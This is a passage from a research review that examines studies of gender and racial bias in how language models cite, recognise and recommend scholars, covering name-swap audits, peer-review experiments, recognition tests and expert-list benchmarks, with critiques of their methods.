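It is unclear why GPT-4o's preference disappeared in balanced pools, since a fixed preference for men's names should have appeared there too. An unbalanced list might make gender more noticeable, or the balanced test might have missed a small effect. Most real reference lists are unbalanced, so a model that favours the majority would tend to help men in engineering and women in psychology.

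He also compared six broad fields. In the comparison of minorities, GPT-4o's preference for men was weakest in the social sciences (0.025) and the humanities (0.028), and ranged from 0.046 to 0.053 in the other four fields. He describes the social sciences as the least biased field across all models, but this does not hold for Claude Haiku, whose NSD in mostly female pools was −0.041 in the social sciences, compared with −0.030 over all fields. The estimates for agriculture are particularly uncertain because they rest on only 30 papers.

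Instructions helped little. A longer prompt told GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet to put relevance first, not to favour men or the majority, and not to guess gender from names. It reduced the NSD modestly but not significantly, and it increased the preference for the majority when most of the names were women's.

In this experiment, only GPT-4o consistently preferred references by men, and only in unbalanced pools. Summaries tend to be broader than this. The paper's abstract reports "a persistent preference for male-authored references", and Berman and colleagues write that language models prefer references by men. The experiment did not vary race, so it cannot show whether models treat Black and White authors differently.

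### Human and machine labels on sources

*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to attribution. For each question, models received ten retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer, and had to answer and cite their sources. The researchers labelled each document as the work of a human or of a language model, then swapped the labels, but did not vary race or gender. They used 500 questions from each of two public test sets.

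They measured bias as the change in citation quality when the labels swapped:

bias = quality with the relevant document labelled human and the rest machine − quality with those labels reversed

Quality is either the share of citations that point to the relevant document or the share of questions for which the model cites it. A positive result means a human label attracts citations. The researchers also measured sensitivity, the average size of the change when they added labels to unlabelled documents. Sensitivity counts changes in both directions as positive, so random variation inflates it, but random changes largely cancel out in the bias measure.

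All three models favoured the human label. In one version of the test, people had written every document and only the labels differed. On one test set, Llama 3 cited the relevant document for 77.6% of questions when the document was labelled human and 69.6% when it was labelled machine. For GPT-4 the figures were 74.0% and 70.6%. The preference remained when the researchers replaced the word "Human" with names from a list of 100 male and female personal names. They did not compare the names with one another, and they suggest race and gender as subjects for future work.

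The models tested in AttriBench sometimes failed to credit an author whose name was in the prompt, and did so more often for some groups, but each group's quotations were different. A useful experiment would give a model the same passages with names that suggest Black and White women and men, rotating the names as in He's pools. Any difference in whom the model cited would then come from the names. The experiment would also measure credit itself, which a relevance ranking does not.

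### Names in peer review

Only one of these experiments tests race. In *Prestige over merit* (2026), Howell, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten articles from the journal PNAS. They gave each article one of 40 invented names, such as Keisha Towns, Gabriela Lopez and Gregory Roberts, and one of four universities. They repeated every combination many times, collecting 402,500 answers.

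Race and gender had very small effects. As editor, the model scored papers 0.2% lower for women than for men, and 0.2% lower for Black authors than for White authors. As reviewer, it scored papers 0.3% lower for Black authors. Neither race nor gender significantly affected its decisions to reject a paper. A less prestigious university lowered the editor's scores by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, and raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%.

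Gender mattered more when combined with prestige. Relative to men, women's risk of a recommendation to reject was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. This result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the result of a similar test for Black authors did not.

Howell and colleagues do not report whether the effects of race and gender compound. Their names cover every combination and their data are public, so anyone could calculate the same interaction contrast that can be calculated from AttriBench's tables. The result would be less precise than one might expect from 402,500 answers, because each combination outside the Asian category has only four names, and repeating the test with those names cannot show how the model would treat others.

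The choice of articles may also have limited how much the names could matter. PNAS had already accepted all ten, so most were probably far from the threshold for rejection. Names might have larger effects on judgments of weaker papers, or on choices between similar ones, as in He's experiment.

The same names had much larger effects when a model had only the names to work from. Howell and colleagues asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, to invent CVs for the 40 authors. In these CVs, 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women had tenure, compared with 53.7% and 40.8% of full-time American faculty. Black authors also had about a fifth fewer publications than White authors. The CVs and the reviews came from different models, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the results of AttriBench, where gaps between groups were generally larger when models relied on memory than when the prompt contained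 the answer.

Gender effects vary by model. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, under men's and women's names that are traditional in English-speaking countries. Most pairs of reviews gave the same score. When the listed university was Gondar, in Ethiopia, Mistral Small rated accepted papers higher under a woman's name in 10.1% of comparisons and under a man's name in 5.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rated rejected papers higher under a woman's name in 13.3% of comparisons and under a man's name in 19.0%.

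Whole-number scores can hide small preferences. For the seven models that allowed it, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. On this measure, Mistral Small's figures for the same accepted papers rose to 54.0% for women and 35.6% for men. These percentages count how often one version scored higher by any margin, so they do not measure the size of the differences.

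### Prestige without names

Prestige can change which work a model recommends even if the model ignores race and gender. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers in answer to a research question. They kept the titles and abstracts the same but swapped other details between prestigious and obscure papers, including the venue, citation count, university and h-index (a measure of an author's citation record). The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases.

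Not all of those changes show a pull towards prestige. The models ran at their default settings, which usually include some randomness, and the 39.2% is not adjusted for how often a model would change its choice if shown the same list twice. In another test, the researchers inflated the credentials of mid-ranking papers. The models chose those papers 27.1% of the time, compared with the 25.6% expected by chance. Prestige evidently affects the models' choices, but the pull towards it is weaker than the 39.2% suggests.

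Instructions again had limited success. A strong instruction to judge only the abstract reduced changes from 44.2% to 31.4%, but a milder one slightly increased them in the three most advanced models combined. The strong instruction more sharply reduced the share of explanations that mentioned markers of authority, from 31.6% to 7.6%. A model that no longer mentions an author's reputation may therefore still be influenced by it.

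| Study | What the researchers changed | Tests gender | Tests race | Tests both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | Authors' names on references | Yes | No | No |
| Abolghasemi and colleagues | Human or machine label on sources | No | No | No |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Name, university, seniority, publication record | Yes | No | No |
| Howell and colleagues | Name and university | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
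| Jinadu and colleagues | Venue, citations, h-index, university | No | No | No |

### What a name signals

Swapping names can show that a model reacts to a name, but not which attributes it associates with that name. Gender is probably the easiest attribute to signal, but names signal it to different degrees. Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière (2025), in *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry*, compared citations of American research with how strongly authors' first names suggest a gender. Only authors with unambiguously masculine names received more citations than their number of publications would predict. Those with feminine, neutral or moderately masculine names received fewer. If models follow the same pattern, an experiment that uses only distinctly male and female names will miss the disadvantage of men with ambiguous names.

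Race is harder to isolate because a name that suggests a Black American may also suggest a generation, a region or a social class. If the Black names in an experiment are more common in poorer families than the White names are, a lower score for the Black names could reflect class as well as race. Using more names per group averages out the quirks of individual names, but it doesn't remove a class difference between the groups. Researchers could choose names that vary in class and age within each racial group, then check whether the racial gap remains.

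Nationality causes a similar problem. Howell and colleagues put Asian American names such as George Yang in one category with names chosen to represent international scholars, such as Li Weihao and Priya Kumar. A model might treat the two groups differently, and the combined category could hide it. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared universities, they matched authors' names to each university's country. Moving a paper from an American university to a Nigerian one therefore changed the name too, so part of what they call affiliation bias could be a reaction to ethnicity or nationality. Howell and colleagues avoided this by pairing each prestigious university with a less prestigious one in the same state.

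Invented names can also belong to real people. One of the Black men in the peer-review audit is called Jermaine Jackson, like the singer from the Jackson 5. A paper's text can reveal who wrote it, too. Before the audit began, GPT-4o-mini identified who had written six of the ten articles with the names removed, so the researchers rewrote the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. He, by contrast, kept the original titles and abstracts, and many of the references were old enough to be in the models' training data. If a model recognised a paper, the invented names might have affected its output less, which would make the measured bias too small.

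Distinctive names represent only some members of a group. Many Black Americans have names that a model would not associate with any race, and an experiment that uses names like Keisha Towns cannot show how the model would treat them. The model might still treat them differently if it can identify them, but detecting that requires an experiment with real people.

It may matter little to an author who loses credit whether the model reacted to her race, class or nationality. Hiding names while a model ranks or scores papers would remove all these cues, and Howell and colleagues recommend it for peer review. A reference tool could likewise select papers with the names hidden and restore them afterward. But a model needs names to identify who wrote a line or to decide whether to mention the author.

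## Which real scholars models recognise

Recognition tests can show what a model has learned about real authors, which experiments with invented authors cannot. Researchers give a model a real person's name, ask for facts about that person, and check the answer. A model recognises a physicist if, for example, it correctly states where she works and with whom. The test needs no quotation, so it can cover thousands of scholars whom nobody quotes.

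A model must have learned a scholar's name to supply it from memory, but a model that recognises the name may still fail to credit her. Language models often learn a fact in only one direction, a weakness that researchers call the reversal curse. A model may therefore describe a scholar correctly when given her name but fail to name her when given her work.

A model may also leave out a name it can recognise. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) found that 36 models recognised the product more often than its creator in seven of ten pairs, such as the programming tool LangChain and Harrison Chase. The most common pattern was that answers about the creator mentioned the product, while answers about the product often left out the creator. Berman and colleagues found the same kind of omission with quotations.

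### Famous people

*Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan, 2024), an early study of gender differences, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name the winners of each Nobel Prize, the winners of the Oscars for best actor and actress, and the founders of companies on a Forbes list. Asking for names is closer to attribution than asking for facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not name the right person at a temperature of zero.

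| | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar winners | 37.5 | 29.2 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Nobel laureates | 24.1 | 35.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Company founders | 94.0 | 95.0 | 60.9 | 65.8 |

GPT-3.5 missed actresses more often than actors, but it missed male Nobel laureates more often than female ones. Fame probably explains the reversal. The female laureates had 3.6 times as many Google results as the male ones on average, while the actresses had 17% fewer than the actors.

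A gap tends to be small when a model gets nearly everyone right or nearly everyone wrong. GPT-4 narrowed the gaps for both prizes because it got nearly every winner right. For founders, the gap grew from one point to five as accuracy rose from almost zero to about a third.

Current models recognise nearly all very famous people. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages, and the models recognised between 93% and 99% of them. Any remaining differences are therefore easier to find among less famous people, who include most scholars.

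### A hundred thousand physicists

*Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. It asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to profile 100,000 physicists from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, giving each one's research areas, affiliations, collaborators and main contributions. The prompt told the models to reply "Not recognized" for anyone they could not identify. A physicist counted as recognised only if the profile matched the database.

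Men have more citations on average, so the researchers used logistic regression to compare women and men with similar records:

log-odds of recognition = β₀ + β₁ × male + β₂ × impact + β₃ × career stage

Impact here means citation and publication counts. If β₁ is above zero, the model recognises men more often than women with the same impact at the same career stage. The researchers ran the same regression on whether each physicist had a Wikipedia page, then converted the results into predicted rates.

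| | Women, no controls | Men, no controls | Women, all controls | Men, all controls | Gap after controls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80% | 2.79% | 1.52% | 2.34% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.45% | 1.27% | 0.59% | 1.16% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24% | 0.83% | 0.45% | 0.69% | 0.24 |
| Wikipedia page | 0.64% | 1.26% | 1.12% | 1.07% | −0.05 |

All three models recognised men more often than women after controls (p < 0.0001), but with 100,000 people even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. GPT-4o's gap is about one physicist in 400, yet it is roughly four standard errors from zero. The gaps are very small in percentage points but large in proportion, since the models recognised men 1.5 to 2 times as often as women with similar records.

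The proportion matters little when someone asks about a randomly chosen physicist, because they will almost always learn nothing, whatever the physicist's gender. It matters more when a model suggests physicists from memory, because the model can only draw on the few it can recall, and the proportion affects how many of those are women.

The gap in percentage points is also much wider among prominent physicists. For those with at least 10,000 citations, Claude recognised 71% of men and 57% of women, GPT-4o 52% and 41%, and Gemini 45% and 36%. DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers added for this test, recognised 81% and 70%. Only the ratio between the rates for men and women narrows in this group, although Liu and colleagues describe the gap itself as narrowing. Some of the gap may remain because the men above the threshold have more citations than the women above it, and they do not mention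 any further adjustment for this group.

Results from other fields are weaker. Among highly cited scholars, GPT-4o recognised 47% of men and 32% of women in education, 57% and 48% in social science, and 46% and 43% in health sciences. None of these gaps is statistically significant on its own. Pooling the three, weighted by precision, gives a gap of about four points in favour of men, with a p-value of about 0.06.

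The researchers also tried the reverse task, giving a model a description and asking for the name. Given only the field and affiliations, it named 26% of women and 27% of men. With publications added, it named 47% of women and 42% of men. This task most resembles attribution, and the results show no male advantage, but the women's figures are uncertain by about 12 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gap.

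### How much of the gap is real

The design of the main test could have inflated the gap. To pass, a profile had to match the database on the physicist's gender and region, although the prompt asked for neither. If the check inferred gender from pronouns, a profile that described a woman's work correctly but used "he" would have failed. Models that default to "he" for physicists would then appear to recognise fewer women than they do. Scoring the same answers without the gender requirement would show whether this happened. The paper also does not explain where its gender labels came from.

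The recognition rates are hard to reconcile. According to an appendix, 14.4% of Claude's output, 10.4% of Gemini's and 3.0% of GPT-4o's matched the database, far above the rates in the regressions. The appendix figures may be shares of the profiles the models attempted, rather than of all 100,000 physicists.

The controls removed about 60% of the raw gap for Claude and GPT-4o, and 30% for Gemini. Citations are a rough measure of exposure, as search results are in AttriBench, so a better measure might shrink the gap further. But controlling for citations hides any disadvantage that comes from under-citation.

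With the same controls, there is no significant gender gap in who has a Wikipedia page (−0.0005, p = 0.571). The p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.1 percentage points, which rules out a gap even as large as GPT-4o's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models amplify gender disparities relative to Wikipedia. This seems right about Wikipedia, but models also learn from news, university websites and papers, which may mention women less often than men with similar citations.

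### Whether a Wikipedia page causes recognition

Models were much more likely to recognise physicists who had a Wikipedia page. After controlling for impact and career stage, having a page was associated with higher recognition, by 9.7 percentage points for Claude, 10.9 for Gemini and 7.2 for GPT-4o. But people with pages are usually prominent in ways that citations don't measure, so the page may reflect their exposure rather than cause it.

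To get closer to a causal estimate, Liu and colleagues found 53 physicists whose pages were created between the training cutoffs of two versions of Claude, and compared them with similar physicists. A model's training data contains nothing from after its cutoff, which was October 2023 for Claude 3 and April 2024 for Claude 3.5, so only Claude 3.5 could have learned from these pages.

The comparison used inverse probability weighting. A regression first estimates each person's probability p of getting a page, given their record. Each physicist without a new page then receives a weight of p ÷ (1 − p), so someone with a 20% chance of getting a page counts 0.25 and someone with a 50% chance counts 1. The weighted group should then resemble the 53, apart from the pages:

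effect = recognition rate of the 53 − weighted recognition rate of the others

The estimate was 27 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 37. This means Claude recognised about 14 more of the 53 scholars than it would have if nothing had set them apart.

The Wikipedia pages may not have caused the 27-point difference. Volunteers often write about a scientist after a prize, a discovery or a death, and the same event produces news stories and tributes. The weights cannot correct for this because they are based on the scientist's record and don't account for recent events. The paper also doesn't report how often Claude 3 recognised the two groups. If it already recognised the 53 more often, part of the difference existed before the pages were written.

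Newer models also improve more at recognising some people than others. Across their 36 models, Li and Shi found that recognition of computer science faculty rose by about 30 points for each year later a model's training cutoff was, compared with seven points for gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the 53 were better known than their citations suggest, a newer model might have improved more at recognising them even without the pages.

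Li and Shi also checked whether appearing in a new document makes a person recognisable. For people credited on DeepSeek-V3's technical report, recognition was 11 points higher in models trained after its publication than in models trained before it. For established comparison groups, recognition rose by 35 points across the same split, so the report itself seems to have added nothing. This shows why a before-and-after comparison needs a control group. The finding does not contradict the Wikipedia result, because a biography provides far more to learn than a name in a long author list.

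A better test would add physicists whose pages appeared shortly after April 2024, too late to be in Claude 3.5's training data. If the model also recognised these physicists unusually often, the events that prompted the pages would be a more likely cause than the pages themselves.

Even if having a page causes recognition, it explains little of the gender gap. Before controls, men were 0.62 percentage points more likely to have a page. If a page raises recognition by 27 points, this difference would account for only about 0.17 points of Claude's raw 2.0-point gap. After controls, women were slightly more likely to have a page, so having one explains none of the remaining gap. Women's pages could still be shorter or less widely linked, but the study did not measure this.

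### Lists of co-authors

*Measuring biases in AI-generated co-authorship networks* (2025) tested what GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B know about computer scientists by asking for each scientist's co-authors and comparing the answers with two databases. The models were more accurate for people with Asian or White names, especially among less prominent researchers, and their answers overrepresented both groups. The study found no significant gender difference in accuracy.

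A follow-up, *Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025), tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral on 1,596 scholars from ten fields and eight world regions. Half came from the most cited quarter of scholars and half from the least cited quarter. The researchers measured the share of each scholar's known co-authors whose surnames the model produced. With OpenAlex as the reference, DeepSeek scored 0.70 for the highly cited group and 0.35 for the other. With Google Scholar, which lists far fewer co-authors, it scored 0.21 and 0.09. The researchers did not analyse gender.

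Kalhor and Mashhadi counted a surname as correct if its spelling was more than 60% similar to a real co-author's, so a model that guessed "Wang" would get credit for "Yang". OpenAlex lists about 172 co-authors per scholar, which makes chance matches likely. When they raised the threshold to 90%, DeepSeek's OpenAlex scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10. The gap between the two groups remains and is proportionally larger, but many of the original matches were probably accidental.

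The follow-up cites the earlier study to support this threshold. If the earlier study matched names just as loosely, short and common surnames could have raised the models' apparent accuracy for Asian researchers, but loose matching would not explain the advantage of White names.

The follow-up also excluded answers that named nobody, or named only people who could not be confirmed in the databases. These are the clearest failures of recognition. If they were more common for little-cited scholars, the scores understate the gap between the two groups.

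The earlier study found no gender difference, which does not refute the physicist result because the two differed in models, fields and task: one involved naming collaborators and the other describing someone's work. A woman's co-authors may also be mostly men, in which case her score partly reflects how well the model recalls their names.

### What predicts recognition

Citations do not closely predict recognition, so controlling for them may not give a fair comparison between groups. Li and Shi's NameRank score is the share of 36 language models that recognise a person or thing. They gave each model a name and a short description, such as a job and field. A judge model then checked whether the answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that the description did not reveal. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, so guessing added very little to the scores.

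Among 603 researchers, the h-index explained about 22% of the variation in NameRank, and citation counts explained about as much. Earlier, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that the two together explained about 35% among 345 computer scientists. Few researchers with low citation counts were widely recognised, but many with high counts were still obscure to most models.

Recognition also depends partly on where people work and what they have made. Computer science faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a NameRank of 0.79, and those in the United States as a whole had 0.64, compared with 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. Faculty at MIT and Berkeley outscored those at UC San Diego and UC Irvine even at similar citation levels. Scholars who had created a well-known tool or method also scored higher. If women or Black scholars have fewer of these advantages,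 a regression that controls only for citations will still show a gap.

NameRank also gives a more recent estimate of the gender gap, because its panel includes models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Among computer science faculty, men scored 0.085 higher than women (p = 0.004), a difference of about three models out of 36. The gaps in two smaller groups of researchers were 0.025 and 0.055, neither statistically significant. All three results are statistically compatible with a single gap of about 0.06. The gaps are differences between simple averages, without controls for citations, so they cannot show whether the models treat equally prominent men and women differently.

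Among writers, who are more like the authors in AttriBench, the gap between men and women was only 0.015 and not significant. Li and Shi did not match the 62 men and 80 women in this group on fame, but the result suggests that a model can recognise male and female writers about equally well and still be worse at linking women to lines they wrote.

Absolute scores depend heavily on which model judges the answers. In a sample of answers about computer science faculty, Gemini 3 Flash counted 58% as showing recognition and GPT-5.1 counted 28%. The judge may also rely on its training data to confirm a fact, which could favour the people best covered in that data.

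### Race, region and names

Most of these studies have no measure of race. Liu and colleagues found larger differences between regions than between genders. After controls, Claude recognised 3.3% of physicists at North American institutions and 0.8% of those at Asian ones. But region is based on where people work, so a Black physicist and a White physicist at the same American university are counted together.

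Shared names also complicate the comparison. After controlling for citations, Li found that models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames 22.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for researchers with distinctive names. A model may be trained on text about many people called Wei Zhang without learning which one did what. Databases also mix up people who share a name, and some researchers in Li's sample who seemed famous but went unrecognised had been credited with the citations of namesakes in other fields. Liu and colleagues also relied on OpenAlex, so such errors could make models seem worse at recognising Asian physicists than they are.

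None of these studies estimates disparities for race and gender together. Rhue and colleagues studied only gender, Kalhor and Mashhadi studied fields and regions, and Liu and colleagues analysed gender and region separately. The earlier co-author study covered both gender and ethnicity, but its abstract reports them separately. Li and Shi inferred gender from first names with software that cannot classify most romanised East Asian names, so most people with those names were left out of the gender comparison.

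AttriBench's race-and-gender set could fill this gap. Researchers could ask models what they know about each author in the set and estimate an interaction contrast for recognition, with a standard error of less than four points for any one model. They could also check whether models still leave out Black women's names more often when they recognise the authors equally well, which would be a sharper test of omission.

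## Who appears when models list experts and references

When someone asks a language model for ten leading physicists or a reading list on a topic, the model chooses the names. Audits of lists drawn from memory have produced conflicting results on both gender and race. One might expect these lists to favour men, because Liu and colleagues found that models recognise men more often than women with similar records.

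Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, found no significant bias. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 for 50 important scholars in each of four fields: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. They repeated each request at three times of day and compared the answers with their own list of 50 scholars per field, chosen by citation counts and manual screening. The shares of men, of racial groups and of scholars from developed countries did not differ significantly between the models' lists and their own, though ChatGPT-4o and GLM-4 named slightly fewer White scholars.

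Hermán, Kovács and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Academic Knowledge Production*, had ChatGPT-4o write literature reviews in 26 research areas. Its references had a higher ratio of women authors than papers in OpenAlex. Their follow-up, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Gender Bias in Academic Knowledge Production* (2025), tested nine models on 497 topics. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited slightly more women than the OpenAlex baseline, while Gemini models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 tended to cite fewer, often significantly.

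In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models for physics experts and compared the answers with records from the American Physical Society and OpenAlex. The lists over-represented White physicists and under-represented Asian physicists.

These studies covered different models and fields, so their results could all be true. But their designs also differ in ways that would lead to different results even if every model behaved the same way.

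### Which population the list should match

Tian and colleagues compared the models' lists with people already selected for prominence, whereas the APS records include physicists at every level. An invented example shows how much this difference can matter. A model names 50 experts in a field, of whom 30 are White, 15 are Asian and five belong to other groups.

| | White | Asian | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
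| Model's list | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| All published authors | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Most-cited authors | 65% | 28% | 7% |

A chi-square test, which Tian and colleagues used, measures how far the list departs from a reference distribution:

χ² = n × Σ (share on the list − share in the reference)² ÷ share in the reference

Here n is the number of names. With three groups, a result above 5.99 is significant at the 0.05 level. The list of 50 names scores 8.3 against all published authors and 0.9 against the most-cited authors. An auditor who used the first comparison would therefore report that the model over-represents White scholars, while one who used the second would report no racial bias.

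The most-cited authors are a reasonable reference for checking whether a model reproduces the field's existing hierarchy. However, a model that matches them also reproduces any bias in who gets cited. Tian and colleagues suggest that training to reduce bias may explain their result, but a model that repeated the best-known names could pass the same test.

ChatGPT-4o tended to cite recent publications. Women have made up a growing share of authors over time, so comparing its citations with papers from all years could make the model appear to favour women. Publication dates cannot explain all the differences between models. Hermán and colleagues still found gender gaps among recent publications, especially in the physical and life sciences.

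### References that do not exist

The models invented most of the references in the follow-up. The share was about 70% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the lowest of the nine models, and 93% for ChatGPT-4o. Invented references don't credit anyone for real work, even when they list a woman as an author.

Suppose a model gives 100 references, 93 of them invented. Women make up 35% of authors on the invented papers and 20% on the seven real ones, so their overall share is 34%. If women wrote 30% of the literature, the model would appear to over-cite them, even though it under-cites them among real papers.

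In the follow-up, Hermán and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B cited too few women when they counted all its references, but too many when they counted only real ones, particularly in the health and life sciences. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B cited too few women even among real references. The finding that ChatGPT-4o cites more women applies mainly to the names it attaches to papers that do not exist.

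The researchers identified invented references by looking for similar titles in OpenAlex. Their baseline included only articles with at least two citations. If they searched only this baseline, they would have counted some obscure but real papers as invented.

Tian and colleagues also got inaccurate answers. When they asked for important papers instead of scholars, precision was 20% for Claude, 15% for ChatGPT-4o and 3% for GLM-4. They rejected any paper with fewer than 100 citations, so the rejected papers include real but little-cited ones as well as invented ones. When they asked for scholars, they also requested a well-known work by each person, which made the names easier to check.

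### Short lists and guesses from names

A test on 50 names can miss a large gap. If 60% of the people on the human list are White, the standard error of the difference between two lists of 50 is about ten percentage points. A gap would have to be about 27 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pooling all four fields would reduce the required gap to about 14 points. Repeating the requests adds little information, because a model tends to name many of the same people each time. The result in *Who Gets Recommended?* is therefore compatible with a moderate bias in either direction.

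All these studies also infer gender or race from names. Tian and colleagues measured how well their labels agreed with those from other software, after correcting for chance. Once the team had removed ambiguous names, the gender labels agreed perfectly, with a score of 1. For race, agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.68 with one program and from 0.33 to 0.38 with another, so conclusions about race could depend on the choice of program.

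Random labelling errors usually make gaps look smaller. With two groups, if a program assigns 20% of each group to the other, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. Errors can also create a gap when they are more common in the reference than on the list. This can happen when the reference is a database that records many authors only by initials, while models tend to give the full names of well-known people.

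### Measuring diversity and parity

Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up? II*, developed the earlier physics audit into LLMScholarBench, a benchmark covering 22 models. In its five kinds of task, models list the top five or top 100 physicists; experts in condensed matter or physics education; physicists active in the 1950s or 2000s; early-career or senior scientists; and "twins", physicists similar to a named person. Some requests for twins are deliberately nonsensical because they name a politician or a fictional character.

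Twenty of the models answered every prompt twice a day for 31 days, from December 19, 2025 to January 18, 2026. For cost reasons, the two Gemini models ran for only ten days in October 2025. The researchers checked each name against APS authors and called the share that matched factuality. They then scored the matched names on two measures:

diversity = −Σ p ln(p) ÷ ln(number of groups)

parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

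Here p is a group's share of the list and q is its share of APS authors. Diversity is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when all groups have equal shares. Parity is 1 when the list has the same composition as the reference.

In the invented example, the list has a diversity of 0.82. Its parity is 0.80 against all published authors and 0.95 against the most-cited ones. A list split equally among the three groups would have perfect diversity, but its parity would be 0.82 against all published authors and 0.68 against the most-cited ones. Raising one score can therefore lower the other, and neither score shows which group gained.

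| Model | Factuality | Gender diversity | Gender parity | Ethnic diversity | Ethnic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
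| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The DeepSeek models' lists had the highest share of verifiable physicists and were also among the most balanced, so an accurate model does not necessarily produce a less representative list. Models from the same company tended to have similar diversity and parity.

The absolute parity scores are harder to interpret. Women make up 32% of authors in physics education, the APS subfield with the highest proportion of women, so their share of all APS authors should be lower. If the measure compared only men and women, an all-male list would score above 0.68. Fifteen of the 22 models averaged below 0.68, which gender balance alone is unlikely to explain. A probable cause is the many APS authors whose gender the software could not infer, if the reference counts them but models rarely list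 them. The scores are better for comparing models than for judging how far any model is from a fair list.

The diversity measure has a similar complication because the researchers treat gender-neutral names as a separate category. A list can therefore score as more diverse without including more women.

Scores also varied by task. Requests for early-career physicists produced the highest gender diversity, 0.87, compared with 0.64 for senior physicists, but their factuality was lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.90. Most of the verified early-career names belonged to established physicists, and only 15% had publication records short enough to qualify. For senior physicists, 80% met the requirement.

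### Asking for a balanced list

Espín-Noboa and Méndez also tested whether users could get more representative lists by asking for them. They added instructions about gender, ethnicity, citations or general diversity to the request for 100 leading physicists.

Averaged across models, asking for equal representation of genders raised gender diversity but lowered factuality, and it barely changed gender parity. Among the gender instructions, asking for only women lowered factuality the most. Factuality remained high when the prompt asked for only men. Among the ethnicity instructions, asking for only Black physicists lowered factuality the most.

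One explanation is that models run out of names. A gender-balanced list of 100 people needs 50 women, and a model that can recall only 30 has to repeat names, stop early or invent people. This shortage would result from the recognition gap that other studies have found.

Some of the drop may come from the reference data. The APS records end in 2020, so a physicist whose first APS paper appeared in 2021 counts as unverified, as does a real physicist who publishes only elsewhere. If women and Black physicists are more common among newcomers, the benchmark would wrongly reject more of the people these instructions are meant to bring in. Checking the unmatched names against a broader, more recent database would show how many the models had invented.

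The instructions also led to more refusals. Some prompts asked for scientists with "perceived Black names", and one refusal described this as racial profiling. A user who asked for Black physicists instead might get an answer more often.

Requests for equal representation mainly improved balance on the attribute they mentioned. Asking for a gender-balanced list did little for ethnic balance, and general requests for diversity reliably improved only gender balance. A list balanced by both gender and race can still leave out an intersectional subgroup. For example, a list of five White women and five Black men includes no Black women. LLMScholarBench scores the attributes separately, so it would not detect their absence.

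Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also hardly changed the lists' diversity or parity. The names varied more from one answer to the next, but names can vary without the lists becoming more diverse, for example when a model replaces one well-known White man with another.

### Adding web search

Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's built-in web search, which lets the models look up names they might not recall. Across the tasks, search reduced gender and ethnic diversity, while parity mostly stayed about the same. On the top-100 task, both diversity and parity fell.

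The detailed results for web search are less favourable than the paper's abstract, which describes search as primarily improving technical quality. About 90% of the names were verifiable without search, and on the top-100 task only Flash showed a small improvement. For most tasks, search also made the models less likely to return a usable list.

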